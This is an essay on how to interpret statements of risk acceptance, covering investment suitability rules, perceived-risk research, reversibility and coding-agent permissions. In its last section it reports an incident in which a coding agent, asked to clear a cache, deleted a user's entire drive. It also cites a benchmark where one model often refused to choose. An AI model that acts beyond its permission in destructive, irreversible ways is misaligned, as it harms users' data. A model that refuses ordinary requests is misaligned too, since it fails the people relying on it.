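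A patient who would accept a 14.5% risk of PML but believes the risk is 31.5% should refuse the drug, and would probably change her mind if she learned the true figure. Another patient may know that the risk is 1 in 10,000 and refuse because her limit is 1 in a million. Both might say "I won't take that risk", but better information about the risk would help only the first.

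## Investors who say they are comfortable with risk

Financial advisers often ask about risk much more vaguely than a doctor can when asking a patient for the highest risk of a particular infection she would accept. Some British firms, for example, asked clients whether they agreed that "Placing some of my money in risky investments is something I like doing", with the choices "yes", "sometimes" and "no". The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, listed this question as poor practice in *Assessing suitability* (2011), because it assumes that the client has invested before and doesn't establish how much money or how much risk she has in mind.

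Suppose a client with £50,000 tells her adviser that she is comfortable with some risk. She might be picturing a fall of 10%, to £45,000, or of 40%, to £30,000. If the investment then grew by 5% a year, it would take about two years to get back to £50,000 after the smaller fall and more than ten years after the larger one. Whether she could wait that long depends on when she needs the money and what else she has to live on. The adviser cannot learn any of this from her statement.

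### Willing to lose and able to lose

British regulators distinguish the risk a client is willing to take from the risk she is able to take. The FSA called the second her capacity for loss, meaning her ability to absorb a fall in the value of her investment. An adviser must consider it whenever a loss would materially harm the client's standard of living.

A surgeon of 40 and a widow of 75 might both say they could live with losing £20,000. The surgeon would make up the loss from her salary, while the widow might have to sell her house. The same loss in pounds is therefore a larger L in the threshold B/L for the widow. She may not have worked this out when she answered, so her willingness can be sincere and still be a bad guide to what she should buy. Some rich clients, by contrast, could easily bear a loss but cannot stand the thought of one.

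The FSA found that most firms asked about customers' willingness to take risk, but many failed to take proper account of their capacity for loss. It reviewed 366 cases it had judged unsuitable between March 2008 and September 2010, and in 199 of them the investment did not match the customer's attitude to risk. These figures do not show how common bad advice was, because the FSA sometimes focused on firms it considered high-risk.

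Some of the trouble came from the questionnaires. The FSA examined 11 tools for measuring a client's attitude to risk and found that nine could easily give a wrong result in some circumstances. One firm let customers answer "neither yes or no" and gave that answer a middling score. On a questionnaire with ten questions scored from 1 to 5, a customer who understands none of them and always chooses the middle answer scores 30 out of 50, and the firm records a moderate appetite for risk. In other tools, changing one answer could move a customer into a higher category.

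The categories also had problems. One firm had a category that allowed no shares, and the next one up allowed more than half the money to go into shares. Others described their categories with words such as "some", "reasonable" and "moderate", which customers could take to mean that only a little of their money was at risk. A few used flattering descriptions such as "you are a sensible investor", which might lead customers to accept a category because they liked the compliment.

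The FSA also criticised a firm that had customers pick a number from 1 to 10, with low risk at one end and high risk at the other. A customer might pick 6 for a level of risk the adviser would call 4, and without more information neither would notice the difference. The final guidance followed in March 2011 with only minor changes to the wording of this draft, according to Professional Adviser's *Your 30-page guide to assessing investment suitability*.

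The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which now regulates advisers, has kept willingness to take risk separate from capacity to bear losses. Its rules in force in December 2026 require an adviser to obtain information about a client's financial situation, including her "ability to bear losses", and about her objectives, including her "risk tolerance".

These rules are about to change. The FCA's consultation paper *CP26/10* (March 2026) proposed a single concept of "attitude to risk" and a proportionate approach to working out what losses a client can bear. The FCA published its final rules on 2 December, and they take effect on 2 June 2027, according to Investment International's *FCA unveils limited scope advice reforms*. The FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice* confirms that firms do not have to use complex psychometric tools or detailed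 questionnaires.

This change is reasonable, given how many of the tools were faulty. An adviser could learn more from a short conversation about amounts of money and dates than from twenty badly scored questions. But a firm could take the change as permission to ask one vague question and write down the answer, which the FSA objected to in 2011.

### Seeing more risk, or minding it more

A client who sold her shares last month may have become less willing to take risks, or she may now think shares are riskier. Weber and Milliman, in *Perceived Risk Attitudes* (1997), tried to distinguish these explanations. They defined a person's perceived-risk attitude as a tendency to choose or avoid the option that person considers riskier, when the options are otherwise about equally good. To measure it, a researcher has to ask people which option they prefer and, separately, which they think is riskier.

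The first of their two studies was the train experiment that Weber later summarised in *Who's Afraid of a Little Risk?*. Its 54 participants, all from the University of Chicago, compared 12 pairs of faster trains and 12 pairs of slower ones. In one pair, train A had a 30% chance of arriving 40 minutes sooner and otherwise saved nothing, while train B had an equal chance of saving 10 or 15 minutes. Both saved about 12 minutes on average.

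The commuters' choices and their judgements of risk both changed with the speed of the trains. They chose the more predictable train 62% of the time when the trains were slower than usual, and the less predictable one 61% of the time when the trains were faster. Among the slower trains, they considered the less predictable one riskier in 85% of cases. Among the faster trains, they considered the more predictable one riskier in 34% of cases, apparently because it offered no chance of a big saving. They chose the less predictable train in 184 of those 219 cases. An observer who saw only these choices would have called them risk-seeking, though they were avoiding the train they considered riskier.

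Weber and Milliman then classified each commuter by three measures of risk attitude and checked whether the classification was the same for faster and slower trains. The last column below gives the share who would have matched by chance if their attitudes to gains and losses were unrelated, calculated from the number of people in each class.

| Measure | Same attitude to gains and losses | Expected by luck |
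|---|---|---|
| Shape of the utility curve | 22% | 26% |
| The same, after allowing for how much each minute was worth to them | 37% | 30% |
| Perceived-risk attitude | 76% | 35% |

By the usual measure, a commuter's attitude to gains gave no clue to his attitude to losses. Perceived-risk attitude was much steadier. (The figure of 87% in Weber's later summary comes from a looser test, which counted anyone who chose the riskier train in more than half the pairs as seeking risk.)

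The second study was closer to an investor's situation. Its participants were 24 graduate students at Chicago, nearly all taking MBAs, who believed they were trying out stock-market software. Each had an imaginary $100,000 and could put any part of it into one of six companies, for ten simulated four-week periods. They did this on two different days. In one session the price of whatever stock they picked mostly rose, by up to 8% a period, and in the other it mostly fell by similar amounts. Four times in each session, they rated the riskiness of every company from 0 to 100.

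Losing money made the students change investments more often. They kept the same investment from one period to the next 55% of the time when they were winning and 30% when they were losing. In the winning session, they preferred two companies whose prices tended to swing more than the market. In the losing session, they moved towards companies that had been their least popular choices when winning. Their risk ratings also changed more in the losing session, where the ratings after the first period were almost unrelated to those after the sixth.

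Yet most students kept the same attitude to the risk they perceived. If even a slight tendency counts as seeking or avoiding risk, 20 of the 24 (83%) had the same attitude in both sessions, but 59% would have matched by chance because most of them avoided risk. A stricter test, which also allowed for people with no clear tendency, is more convincing, because 79% matched and only 38% would have done so by chance. The five students who consistently chose stocks they considered risky also put more of their money into stocks, 83% on average, compared with 46% for the fifteen who consistently avoided them.

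Weber and Milliman found that perceived risk and choice changed together, but they do not claim that the first change caused the second. The two would also change together if students first came to like a stock and then rated it as safer, as the affect heuristic predicts. The prices had moved as well, so some change in the ratings was justified.

An adviser still needs to know whether a client thinks the danger is greater than other people do or dislikes it more. As with the patients who refused natalizumab, better information might help a client who overestimates the danger, but not one who judges it accurately and hates it.

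### Brave on a mountain, careful with money

A person may take physical risks but avoid financial ones, like a skydiver who keeps all her savings in the bank. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, built a questionnaire to measure such differences. For the initial version, 560 students at Ohio State University rated how likely they were to do each of 101 activities. These covered five areas (money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life) and included co-signing a friend's car loan, driving home after three drinks, bungee jumping and cheating in an exam. In an optional second part, respondents could say how risky and how beneficial the activities seemed.

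Each student's willingness to take risks varied across the five areas. Women were more cautious than men in every area except social risks. A comparison with the ratings of risk and benefit suggested that the differences between areas and between men and women came from how risky or beneficial the students thought the activities were, not from how they felt about a given amount of perceived risk.

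The model behind the scale treats a person's preference for a risky option as a weighted sum:

preference = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c.

The weight b is the perceived-risk attitude. It is negative for someone who avoids what she considers risky, and positive for someone drawn to it. Even if the skydiver's b is the same for skydiving and investing, she can jump and still refuse to buy shares if she thinks a jump with a good parachute is fairly safe and the stock market is not, or if she enjoys jumping more than she values the extra return.

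A person's willingness to take risks can depend on which money is at stake. Weber and colleagues cite research in which managers seemed to have different attitudes to risk with their own money than with their company's. The FSA noted that a customer might take little risk with short-term savings and more with a pension. An adviser who hears "I'm comfortable with risk" should therefore at least ask which money the client means.

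### What a self-rating can predict

Other researchers have had more success with a single general question. In *Individual Risk Attitudes*, Thomas Dohmen, Armin Falk and colleagues (2011) studied a German household survey that asked some 22,000 people to rate from 0 to 10 how willing they were to take risks in general. To check the answers against behavior, the researchers put the same question to a separate representative sample of 450 adults, who also made a series of choices for real money. Each choice was between a sure payment, which rose in steps, and an even chance of winning €300 or nothing. People who rated themselves as more willing to take risks tended to hold out for a larger sure payment.

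The survey also asked about willingness to take risks in specific areas such as driving, money, sport, career and health. The answers typically correlated at about 0.5 with one another. The general question was the best all-round predictor of risky behaviour, including owning shares and smoking. Dohmen and his co-authors concluded that people have an underlying willingness to take risks that carries over from one part of life to another, though context also matters.

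In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Renato Frey, Andreas Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of risk taking to 1,507 adults. Some asked people to describe their own willingness to take risks, some asked how often they did risky things such as smoking, and the rest were tasks in which people gambled for money. The self-descriptions were only weakly correlated with the gambling tasks.

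The self-descriptions did agree with one another, well enough for the researchers to extract a general factor, much as psychologists extract general intelligence from different mental tests. This factor was related to the risks people took in real life and was highly stable in the 109 participants who came back six months later. Frey and his colleagues concluded that risk preference is a lasting trait with a general part and parts specific to each area of life. On their evidence, an adviser would do better to ask clients about themselves than to have them play a gambling game.

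The two results about lotteries conflict less than they seem to. In a sample of 450 people, a correlation of just over 0.09 is statistically significant by the usual test but explains less than 1% of the variation between people. A self-rating can therefore predict lottery choices reliably across a large group and still be of little use for predicting what any one person will choose.

This also explains why a 0-to-10 question can be useful to Dohmen and his colleagues even though the FSA condemned a firm for using a similar scale. The researchers needed to know only whether people who gave higher numbers took more risk on average. An adviser whose client answers 7 has to decide how much of the client's money to put into shares, and the scale doesn't link 7 to a percentage.

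Weber and her colleagues think that the amount of risk people take varies a lot from one area of life to another, but that their reaction to risk as they perceive it may be stable. The German question cannot test this, because someone who rates herself 8 may love danger or may think that most things are safe. Either person would give the same answer for years, which would look like a stable trait. Only the one who thinks most things are safe would change her behaviour on learning that she had underestimated a danger.

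### When the adviser is a language model

People now ask chatbots where to put their savings, often as vaguely as they would ask a human adviser. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (2025), Christian Fieberg, Lars Hornuf and colleagues asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 invented investors with different risk preferences and other characteristics. The models generally adjusted the portfolio's risk to suit the investor, and larger models responded more to the investor's characteristics than smaller ones did. So a stated risk tolerance seems to change the advice.

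It is harder to know what a model does when the client's words don't specify how much risk to take. The model then has to choose, and its own attitude to risk could determine the choice. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured such attitudes with gambles. In the basic test, a model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a model that prefers a sure 8 is avoiding risk.

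OpenAI's full-size models became steadily less cautious. GPT-4.1 switched from the gamble to the sure payment when the payment reached about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5. The last figure amounts to risk neutrality, because a risk-neutral model takes a sure 10 but refuses a sure 9, which puts its switching point at about 9.5. Many of the newest models seemed to calculate the gamble's average payoff and choose the larger number, whatever the gamble was about. Most changes to the wording made almost no difference to the choices of Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, including added sentences such as one saying that a financial adviser would review the answer.

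Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and responded more to context, but its answers were less consistent. Its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure payments together or one at a time. Opus 5.5 was more cautious still and often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues worry that the leading models may be becoming either rigidly neutral about risk or so averse to it that they refuse too much.

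Few savers are neutral about risk when the stakes are large. Suppose a man about to retire can keep £60,000 or take a gamble that is equally likely to leave him with £30,000 or £100,000. The gamble is worth £65,000 on average, so a model that maximises the average would take it. The man might well refuse, because he needs £50,000 to live on. But if he has told the model only that he is comfortable with some risk, the model could take the gamble without contradicting him.

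Mikaelson and colleagues tested models on gambles, not investment advice, and they caution that answers about lotteries may not predict what models do in more realistic work. A direct test would give several models the same client, with the same vague statement, and compare the portfolios. Any consistent difference would have to come from the models. The test could then be repeated with a precise statement, such as "I could lose £6,000 but no more", to see how much of the difference disappears.

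### The same words after a market fall

For example, a client has £60,000 in a share fund and will need £40,000 of it in three years to pay off her mortgage. She tells her adviser that she is comfortable with some risk. She expects the fund to return 4 percentage points a year more than a savings account, and rates its riskiness at 30 out of 100. In the formula from Weber and her colleagues, her weight on expected return (a) is 1, her weight on riskiness (b) is −0.1 and her constant (c) is 0. She prefers the fund to the savings account whenever the total is above zero. The total is 4 − 0.1 × 30 = 1, so she keeps the fund.

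The market then falls by 25%, leaving her with £45,000. At the next meeting she again says she is comfortable with some risk, and she means it as much as before. But she now rates the fund at 60. Her preference is 4 − 0.1 × 60 = −2, and she asks to sell.

Her attitude to risk has not changed, but an adviser who looked only at her request might conclude that it had and move her into a more cautious category. She would make the same request if she still rated the fund at 30 but minded risk twice as much, since 4 − 0.2 × 30 is also −2. He can find out whether her rating or her attitude has changed by asking how risky she thinks the fund is and comparing her answer with last year's. If he reminds her that he described falls of this size when she bought the fund, and her rating drops to 35, her preference becomes 0.5 and she will want to stay.

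He should not stop there, because her capacity for loss has changed. When she had £60,000, a fall of 25% still left more than the £40,000 she needs for the mortgage. Another fall of 25% would leave her with £33,750, which is £6,250 too little. So she has good reason to see the fund as more dangerous to her than it was a year ago, even if shares in general are no riskier. She could move £25,000 into savings and leave £20,000 in the fund. Ignoring interest, another fall of 25% would then leave her with exactly £40,000.

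## Decisions that can be undone: reversibility as an unstated condition

A client who keeps her shares after a market fall is counting on having time to recover her losses. Many people who accept a risk also count on being able to recover, though they rarely say so. Jeff Bezos discussed reversibility in his letter to Amazon's shareholders for 2015, where he compared decisions to doors. A few are "one-way doors", which have serious consequences and are hard or impossible to reverse. He wanted people to make these decisions slowly and after wide consultation. Most are "two-way doors", which people can go back through if they dislike the result. He wanted one person with good judgement, or a small group, to make these decisions quickly.

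Bezos mainly worried that large companies are too cautious. He thought they tend to use the slow process for almost everything, and so experiment too little. A year later, in Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he asked about reversible decisions, "so what if you're wrong?" He had just explained that the question applied only where people could change course. Without that context, it might sound like confidence that the decision is right. In Amazon's letter for 2024, his successor Andy Jassy repeats the rule and describes two-way doors as "the vast majority" of the decisions staff make.

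Neither man offered data showing that the rule works. Bezos conceded in a footnote that there was probably some survivorship bias, because companies that habitually rush irreversible decisions go out of business before they get large.

His letter for 2015 also recommends taking any bet with a 10% chance of paying 100 times the stake. Such a bet returns ten times the stake on average but fails nine times out of ten, so the advice suits only someone who can afford to lose and bet again. A firm that staked its survival on one would have a 90% chance of going under. Amazon survived the failure of two earlier ventures, Auctions and zShops, before it launched its marketplace. By 2015, sellers on that marketplace accounted for almost half of the items Amazon sold.

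In everyday talk, people usually leave out the condition that the decision can be undone. Someone who proposes a new office layout by saying "let's just try it" probably expects to move the desks back if nobody likes it. A colleague who says "I'm fine with it" may be assuming the same thing, although her wording, unlike "try", doesn't suggest it. If the new layout meant knocking down a wall, she might want a longer discussion, even if she thought it just as likely to succeed.

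### The threshold when someone can undo the harm

The threshold B/L can take account of this. Let q be the probability that, if the harm happens, someone catches it and undoes it, at a cost c. With probability 1 − q nobody does, and the full loss L remains. The average loss when the harm happens is therefore (1 − q)L + qc, which takes the place of L in the rule for going ahead:

p ≤ B / [(1 − q)L + qc].

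The office manager could save an hour, worth £50 to her, by skipping a backup of records worth £50,000. Suppose the software company keeps its own copy from the night before, and restoring it would cost £100 in the technician's time.

| Chance of undoing a failure (q) | Average loss if the update fails | Highest acceptable probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £50,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | £25,050 | 0.2% |
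| 90% | £5,090 | 1.0% |
| 99% | £599 | 8.3% |
| 99.9% | £150 | 33% |
| 100% | £100 | 50% |

If the manager has a 99% chance of undoing a failure, she can accept a probability of failure more than 80 times as high as she could without the copy. Most of the increase comes when q is already high. Being able to undo half of all failures only doubles her threshold, because each of the other failures still costs £50,000. To accept the technician's estimate of 5%, she needs a q of at least 98.2%. A manager who is 90% sure that the copy will work might say "we can always restore it", but her threshold is only 1%.

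A listener who knows what the records are worth, but not that a copy exists, will conclude from "I'm fine with it" that she puts the chance of failure at 0.1% or less. She may agree with the technician that it is 5%, but accept the update because she thinks the office could easily recover using the copy. The listener has then mistaken her acceptance for a belief that the update will work.

### What has to go right

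The number q covers four conditions. Someone has to notice the failure, notice it in time to undo it, and have the power to undo it or find someone who does, and then the repair has to work. Suppose each condition has a 97% chance of being met. If these chances are independent, the probability that all four are met is about 89%, and the manager's threshold is 0.86%.

Time limits matter most when a harm is hard to see. An update might garble some of the customers' addresses without crashing, with a 10% chance each day that somebody notices. The staff have a 52% chance of noticing in time if the software company keeps its copies for a week, and a 96% chance if it keeps them for 30 days. Provided that restoring a copy always works, the longer period raises the manager's threshold from about 0.2% to 2.3%, although the update is just as likely to go wrong.

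A repair can also be incomplete. If the copy lacks the latest day's orders, worth £400, each repair costs £500 in total. With q at 99%, this lowers the threshold from 8.3% to 5.0%.

Often someone else controls the means of undoing a decision and may prefer that nobody uses it. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, argue that shops can afford to accept returns because most dissatisfied customers never return anything. A shop can discourage them further by requiring the original tags, making them post the goods to another state or delaying the refund. A buyer who says "I can always take it back" may be right about the shop's policy and still be unlikely to return the goods.

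Some actions look reversible because part of them can be undone. An employee who regrets sending a client an angry email can delete her own copy, and some email programs let her cancel the message for a few seconds after she presses "send". Once the client has read it, she can apologise, but she cannot make him forget it. How much of the damage the apology repairs, if any, depends on him.

Some effects of a customer data leak are easier to repair than others. Suppose the office accidentally puts its customer file on a public website and removes it an hour later. The office may never find out who copied the file. Customers can change a password in a minute and get a new card number within days, but they can't change their date of birth. If the office truthfully says "We took it down straight away", customers still learn little about how much of the harm has been undone.

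An untested backup is different because nobody knows whether restoring it would work. The manager may put q at 99% because the software company promises nightly copies, unaware that the copying program stopped working last spring. Her statement that she accepts the risk is still sincere, but it rests on a probability estimate about the backup that she may never have made consciously. Someone could check that estimate by restoring a copy on a spare computer.

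### The value of waiting to learn

Reversibility reduces the harm a decision can do. It also matters because people often learn more after they decide. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much preserving it will be worth. The owner can still develop it later if she preserves it now, but she cannot undo the development. The economist Claude Henry published a similar argument in the same year. The OECD credits them with the idea of quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only if the outcome is uncertain and the decision-maker has a chance of learning more.

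Suppose a landowner is thinking of felling an ancient wood to build a holiday park. The project is equally likely to gain her 60 or lose her 40, in thousands of pounds. If she goes ahead now, the average result is

0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10.

She could instead wait a year, at a cost of 5, and find out whether enough people want to stay there. She would then build only if the news was good, and the average result would be

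0.5 × 60 − 5 = 25.

Waiting is better by 15, even though felling the wood today is a good bet on average and she doesn't dislike risk. A listener might wrongly conclude from her "not yet" that she is timid or thinks the project will probably fail.

In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) separates the value of learning from the net value of postponing. If the landowner waited a year and learned nothing, she would still build, and the average result would be 10 − 5 = 5. Learning raises it from 5 to 25, so the information is worth 20 to her. The net value of postponing is 15, because she pays 5 for the delay.

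Whether waiting is better depends on how accurate her market research is. If it is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 15, which still beats building now. At 70%, waiting is worth 10, the same as building now, and below 70% building now is better. Later economists also found that the case for waiting holds less generally when people can choose how much to build rather than only whether to build.

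The same arithmetic provides a better argument for Amazon's rule than Bezos gave. Suppose the landowner could open the park without felling the wood, and close it at a total cost of 8 if it did badly. Trying it would be worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 8 = 26, slightly more than waiting. She does better to try the project than to spend a year studying it whenever failure would cost her less than 10. "Let's just try it" can therefore be a sensible way to learn, even for someone who thinks failure is as likely as success.

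Suppose the office manager thinks there is an 80% chance that the untested copy works as promised, giving a q of 99%, and a 20% chance that it is useless. Her overall q is then 79% and her threshold is below 0.5%, so at the technician's 5% she should make her own backup. If she tested the copy first and found that it worked, she could skip the backup and gain about £20 on average, after allowing for the risk. The test has an 80% chance of giving that result, so it is worth about £16 for one update. If the office updates its software every week and the result stays valid for a year, the test is worth over £800.

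### Temporary and permanent side effects

If people care about reversibility, they should accept a lower probability of permanent harm than of temporary harm for the same benefit. Some of the medical surveys fit this. Among the people with multiple sclerosis, the median limit on acceptable risk was 1,000 times lower for a kidney injury requiring lifelong dialysis than for an infection requiring a hospital stay. Patients with ulcerative colitis also accepted less risk of cancer than of serious infection.

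These comparisons do not isolate permanence, because dialysis and cancer are also much worse than most infections while they last. In the multiple sclerosis survey, thyroid injury meant taking medication for life, yet its median limit was the same as for infection, which suggests that permanence alone may matter less. The limit for liver injury, which meant blood tests, was a tenth as high. Patients may have reasoned that a daily tablet replaces most of what a damaged thyroid no longer does, so the permanent loss is small. But the limits for thyroid injury and infection both equalled the survey's starting figure, which may have hidden a difference between them.

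A cleaner experiment would describe one side effect, such as deafness in one ear, and tell half the patients that it lasts a month and the other half that it lasts for life. For a patient with 40 years to live, the permanent version lasts 480 times as long. If she only counted the months, her highest acceptable risk should be 480 times lower for the permanent version. A smaller difference might mean that she expects to get used to the deafness, and a larger one might mean that she minds permanence for its own sake.

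The potential kidney donors who mentioned that kidney failure is treatable give more direct evidence. Their reason for accepting the risk was that doctors could treat the failure, not that it was unlikely. The remedy is far from complete, though, because dialysis or a transplant leaves a patient much worse off than before the failure.

### A criterion beside probability and damage

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) made reversibility a formal part of judging risks in its 1998 report on global environmental risks. Klinke and Renn (1999) explain the council's method, which they had largely developed, in *Prometheus Unbound*. The eight criteria are probability, damage, the uncertainty of the estimates, how widely the damage would spread, how long it would last, whether people could restore the earlier situation, how long the damage would take to appear, and how much social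 conflict the risk causes.

Klinke and Renn treat how long damage lasts and whether it can be reversed as separate criteria. A river that people could clean may stay polluted for decades if nobody does. Their other example of restoration is replanting a forest, which would bring back the trees much sooner than everything that had lived among them.

The council sorted risks into a normal area, a border area and a prohibited area. According to the Bundesregierung (2000), Germany's federal government, the damage from a normal risk, such as a landfill for household waste, is largely reversible. Damage that is particularly hard to reverse is one feature of the border area, which includes landfills for hazardous waste. The council wanted measures to bring these risks back into the normal area. Risks in the prohibited area, such as a nuclear winter, are so grave that governments should normally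 ban the activity that creates them, unless society agrees to run the risk for the activity's benefits.

Klinke and Renn accept multiplying probability by damage and comparing the result with the benefit for normal risks, but not for risks in the other two areas. A regulator who compared only expected losses would treat a 10% chance of £1 million of damage that a town could clean up the same as a 0.1% chance of £100 million of permanent damage, because the expected loss is £100,000 in both cases.

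Klinke and Renn are concerned with cases where regulators don't know L and p accurately. In those cases, reversibility matters beyond its effect on L because it lets people correct a bad estimate. A town that underestimates a harm can stop and clean up once it finds out, but only if the harm is reversible. This is close to Arrow and Fisher's reason for waiting. If regulators did know L and p accurately, considering irreversibility separately would count it twice, since a permanent harm should already have a larger L.

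The council's advice on long-lasting pollutants follows the same logic. Such substances spread around the world and build up in living things, often before anyone knows what they do. The council recommended developing substitutes and limiting the use of pollutants with unknown effects to areas small enough to oversee. This limit gives people a better chance of dealing with the damage if a chemical turns out to be dangerous, though it does not make the chemical safer.

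Klinke and Renn also describe a type of risk that people accept because they assume someone will repair the harm. They call it Cassandra, after the Trojan prophetess whom nobody believed, and their examples include human-caused climate change. Both the probability and the damage are high, but the damage comes long after its cause. The delay makes people feel falsely safe, and they can use the belief that someone will find a remedy in time as an excuse to do nothing. Someone who says "we'll deal with it when it happens" may fully agree that it will happen, but they are assuming that a remedy will exist by then, and that assumption needs checking.

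### Wanting to be able to change one's mind

People often want to be able to reverse a decision even when they are unlikely to do so. Gilbert and Ebert described two versions of an experiment to 89 Harvard students. In both, participants would choose an art poster to take home, but only one version allowed them to swap it during the following month. About 66% of the students preferred the version that allowed a swap, and 84% thought the average student would prefer it.

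In the experiment itself, other students ranked nine posters and chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. The experimenter told them whether they could swap only after they had chosen. Fifteen minutes later, those who could not swap ranked their poster 0.71 places higher on average, while those who could swap hardly changed their ranking. The experimenter asked another group to predict their later rankings, and they did not expect the chance to swap to make any difference.

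Students on a photography course behaved similarly. Each made two prints and gave one away. Some had a few days to swap the print they had kept for the other, but only one student did. Those who could not swap grew fonder of their prints than those who could, and the difference remained after the deadline had passed. Gilbert and Ebert think that people start looking for the good points of a choice once they know they cannot change it. *Reversible decisions* (2013) describes three further studies of why people are less satisfied with choices they can reverse.

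These experiments were small, with 25 students in the photography comparison and 29 in the poster one, and the students risked only ending up with a slightly less attractive picture. If the effect is real, keeping a decision open reduces the benefit B a little. That could matter for posters, but it would hardly matter for the office records, because losing a tenth of B lowers the threshold by a tenth, while a reliable copy raises it more than eighty-fold. Gilbert and Ebert acknowledge that being able to reverse a decision is valuable when someone might be making a dreadful mistake, such as choosing a job or a spouse with little information.

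### Is everything irreversible?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to this distinction in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), noting that time runs in only one direction, so any loss is in a sense irreversible. If he is right, Bezos's two-way doors do not exist, because even if the staff move the desks back, they never recover the afternoon they spent moving them. In *Irreversibility* (2010), Sunstein makes the same point about a wider range of subjects, including medicine and public health.

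Sunstein proposes two ways to make the word useful. One relies on option value, the benefit of keeping choices open until more information arrives, as the landowner does when she waits. The other treats some losses as different in kind, or even unique, such as the extinction of a species.

Treating reversibility as a matter of degree is enough for most everyday decisions. The lost afternoon and any scratched desks are part of c, the cost of undoing the change. People call the new layout reversible because c is small compared with what they hope to gain, and they call knocking down a wall irreversible even though a builder could put up another one. The formula needs only c and the chance that the repair will work, so nobody has to classify the decision as reversible or irreversible.

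The formula is harder to apply to unique losses. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) describes losses that nobody can restore or fully remedy, and adds that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a remedy is enough. If a woman loses the only photographs of her mother and an insurer pays her £500, a judge cannot tell how much of the loss the money makes up for. She may be unable to put a figure on L herself, and without one the formula gives no threshold.

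Sunstein also discusses a principle of paying a premium to keep things as they are while people learn more. That can be good advice for the landowner, but waiting may also cause irreversible losses. Jassy's letter describes a persistent feeling that "there are closing windows all around us", which is why he wants Amazon's staff to move fast. If a year's delay let a rival open first and cut the landowner's possible gain from 60 to 30, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 30 − 5 = 10, no more than building at once. If the delay would reduce the gain any further, she should build now, even though she cannot bring back the wood.

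### Do speakers really assume it?

None of these researchers asked people who had just said "I'm fine with it" whether they assumed they could reverse the decision. The kidney donors come closest, since some of them mentioned treatment. Gilbert and Ebert found that most students want the option to reverse a decision when someone offers it, but people can want that option without assuming they have it. The students who chose posters did so before they knew whether they could swap, so asking them then what they expected would have been a good test.

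People also accept the risk of harms that they know are permanent. Those who said they would run a 1 in 2 risk of death to donate a kidney cannot have thought death was reversible. Smokers and mountaineers don't generally expect to be able to undo the harm they risk either. If Bezos is right that large companies treat many reversible decisions as irreversible, their staff often fail to notice that they can undo a decision.

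An experiment could measure how common the assumption is. Researchers might ask office workers whether they would be fine with moving to a new filing system, without mentioning whether they could return to the old one. They would then ask half of those who agreed whether they had expected to be able to go back, and tell the other half that the move was permanent to see how many changed their minds. If many changed their minds but few had expected a way back, it would be wrong to say that people had meant the condition all along, because they would have adopted it only when someone pointed it out.

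Until someone runs such an experiment, "she meant as long as we can undo it" is often a charitable reading by the listener. It is probably a good one for "let's just try it", and for any small change that people can usually reverse. It is weaker for "some risk is okay", because the speaker may have thought about permanent harm and accepted it, or may not have thought about it at all. Wrongly assuming the condition usually causes a short delay while the listener checks, but wrongly leaving it out could lead the office to knock down a wall she had not agreed to remove. A colleague who is about to call the builders should therefore ask her whether she knew that the new layout included this.

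## Users who let a coding agent act without asking

A coding agent is a program, built around a language model, that writes software and also acts on the user's computer. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* explains that it can search files, use login keys and contact outside services, which an ordinary chatbot does not do. An agent that is unsure about an action can ask the user first, but the user may have told it not to.

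The agent works in a loop. The user types a request, such as "fix the failing test", and the model produces a command. The surrounding program runs the command and returns the output to the model, which then produces the next command. A single request can lead to hundreds of commands. The program can pause before any command to ask for the user's approval, and the user's settings determine when it does.

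Google's coding tool Antigravity has three settings for terminal commands. "Off" requires the agent to get approval for every command that is not on a list of exceptions. "Auto" lets the agent decide which commands need approval, and "Turbo" lets it run commands without asking. Warp, another tool for running commands, has one list of commands that run automatically and another of commands that always bring up a prompt. The second list, which by default includes file deletion and downloads, overrides the first.

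With one click, a user who chooses "Turbo" gives the agent permission to run commands it has not yet produced, for tasks the user may not have thought of. Suppose each command has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying something important, and the agent runs 200 commands in a session. The chance of at least one such loss is about 2% per session and 63% over fifty sessions. A user who considered only a single command when he clicked may have judged its danger correctly but accepted far more risk than he realised.

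### The cache and the D: drive

Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, lost a whole drive this way soon after Google launched Antigravity in November 2025. According to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), he knew only a little programming and was using Turbo mode to build a tool that would sort his photographs into folders by rating.

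The program's server needed restarting, and its cache had to be cleared first, Windows Central reported. Tassos asked the agent to clear the project's cache, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*. A cache holds temporary files that a program can usually recreate, so clearing one is normally harmless. But the agent ran a deletion command on the top level of his D: drive instead of the project's folder. The command bypassed the Recycle Bin, and he could not recover the files, though he had most of them on another drive.

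Tassos had agreed that the agent could run commands without asking, and he had asked it to clear a cache, so it had permission to delete the cache without a prompt. The setting also made it technically possible for the agent to delete everything else on the drive, but did not give it permission to do so. When Tassos asked whether he had ever permitted the deletion, the agent answered that he "absolutely did not". That answer was correct, although a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of what caused the mistake.

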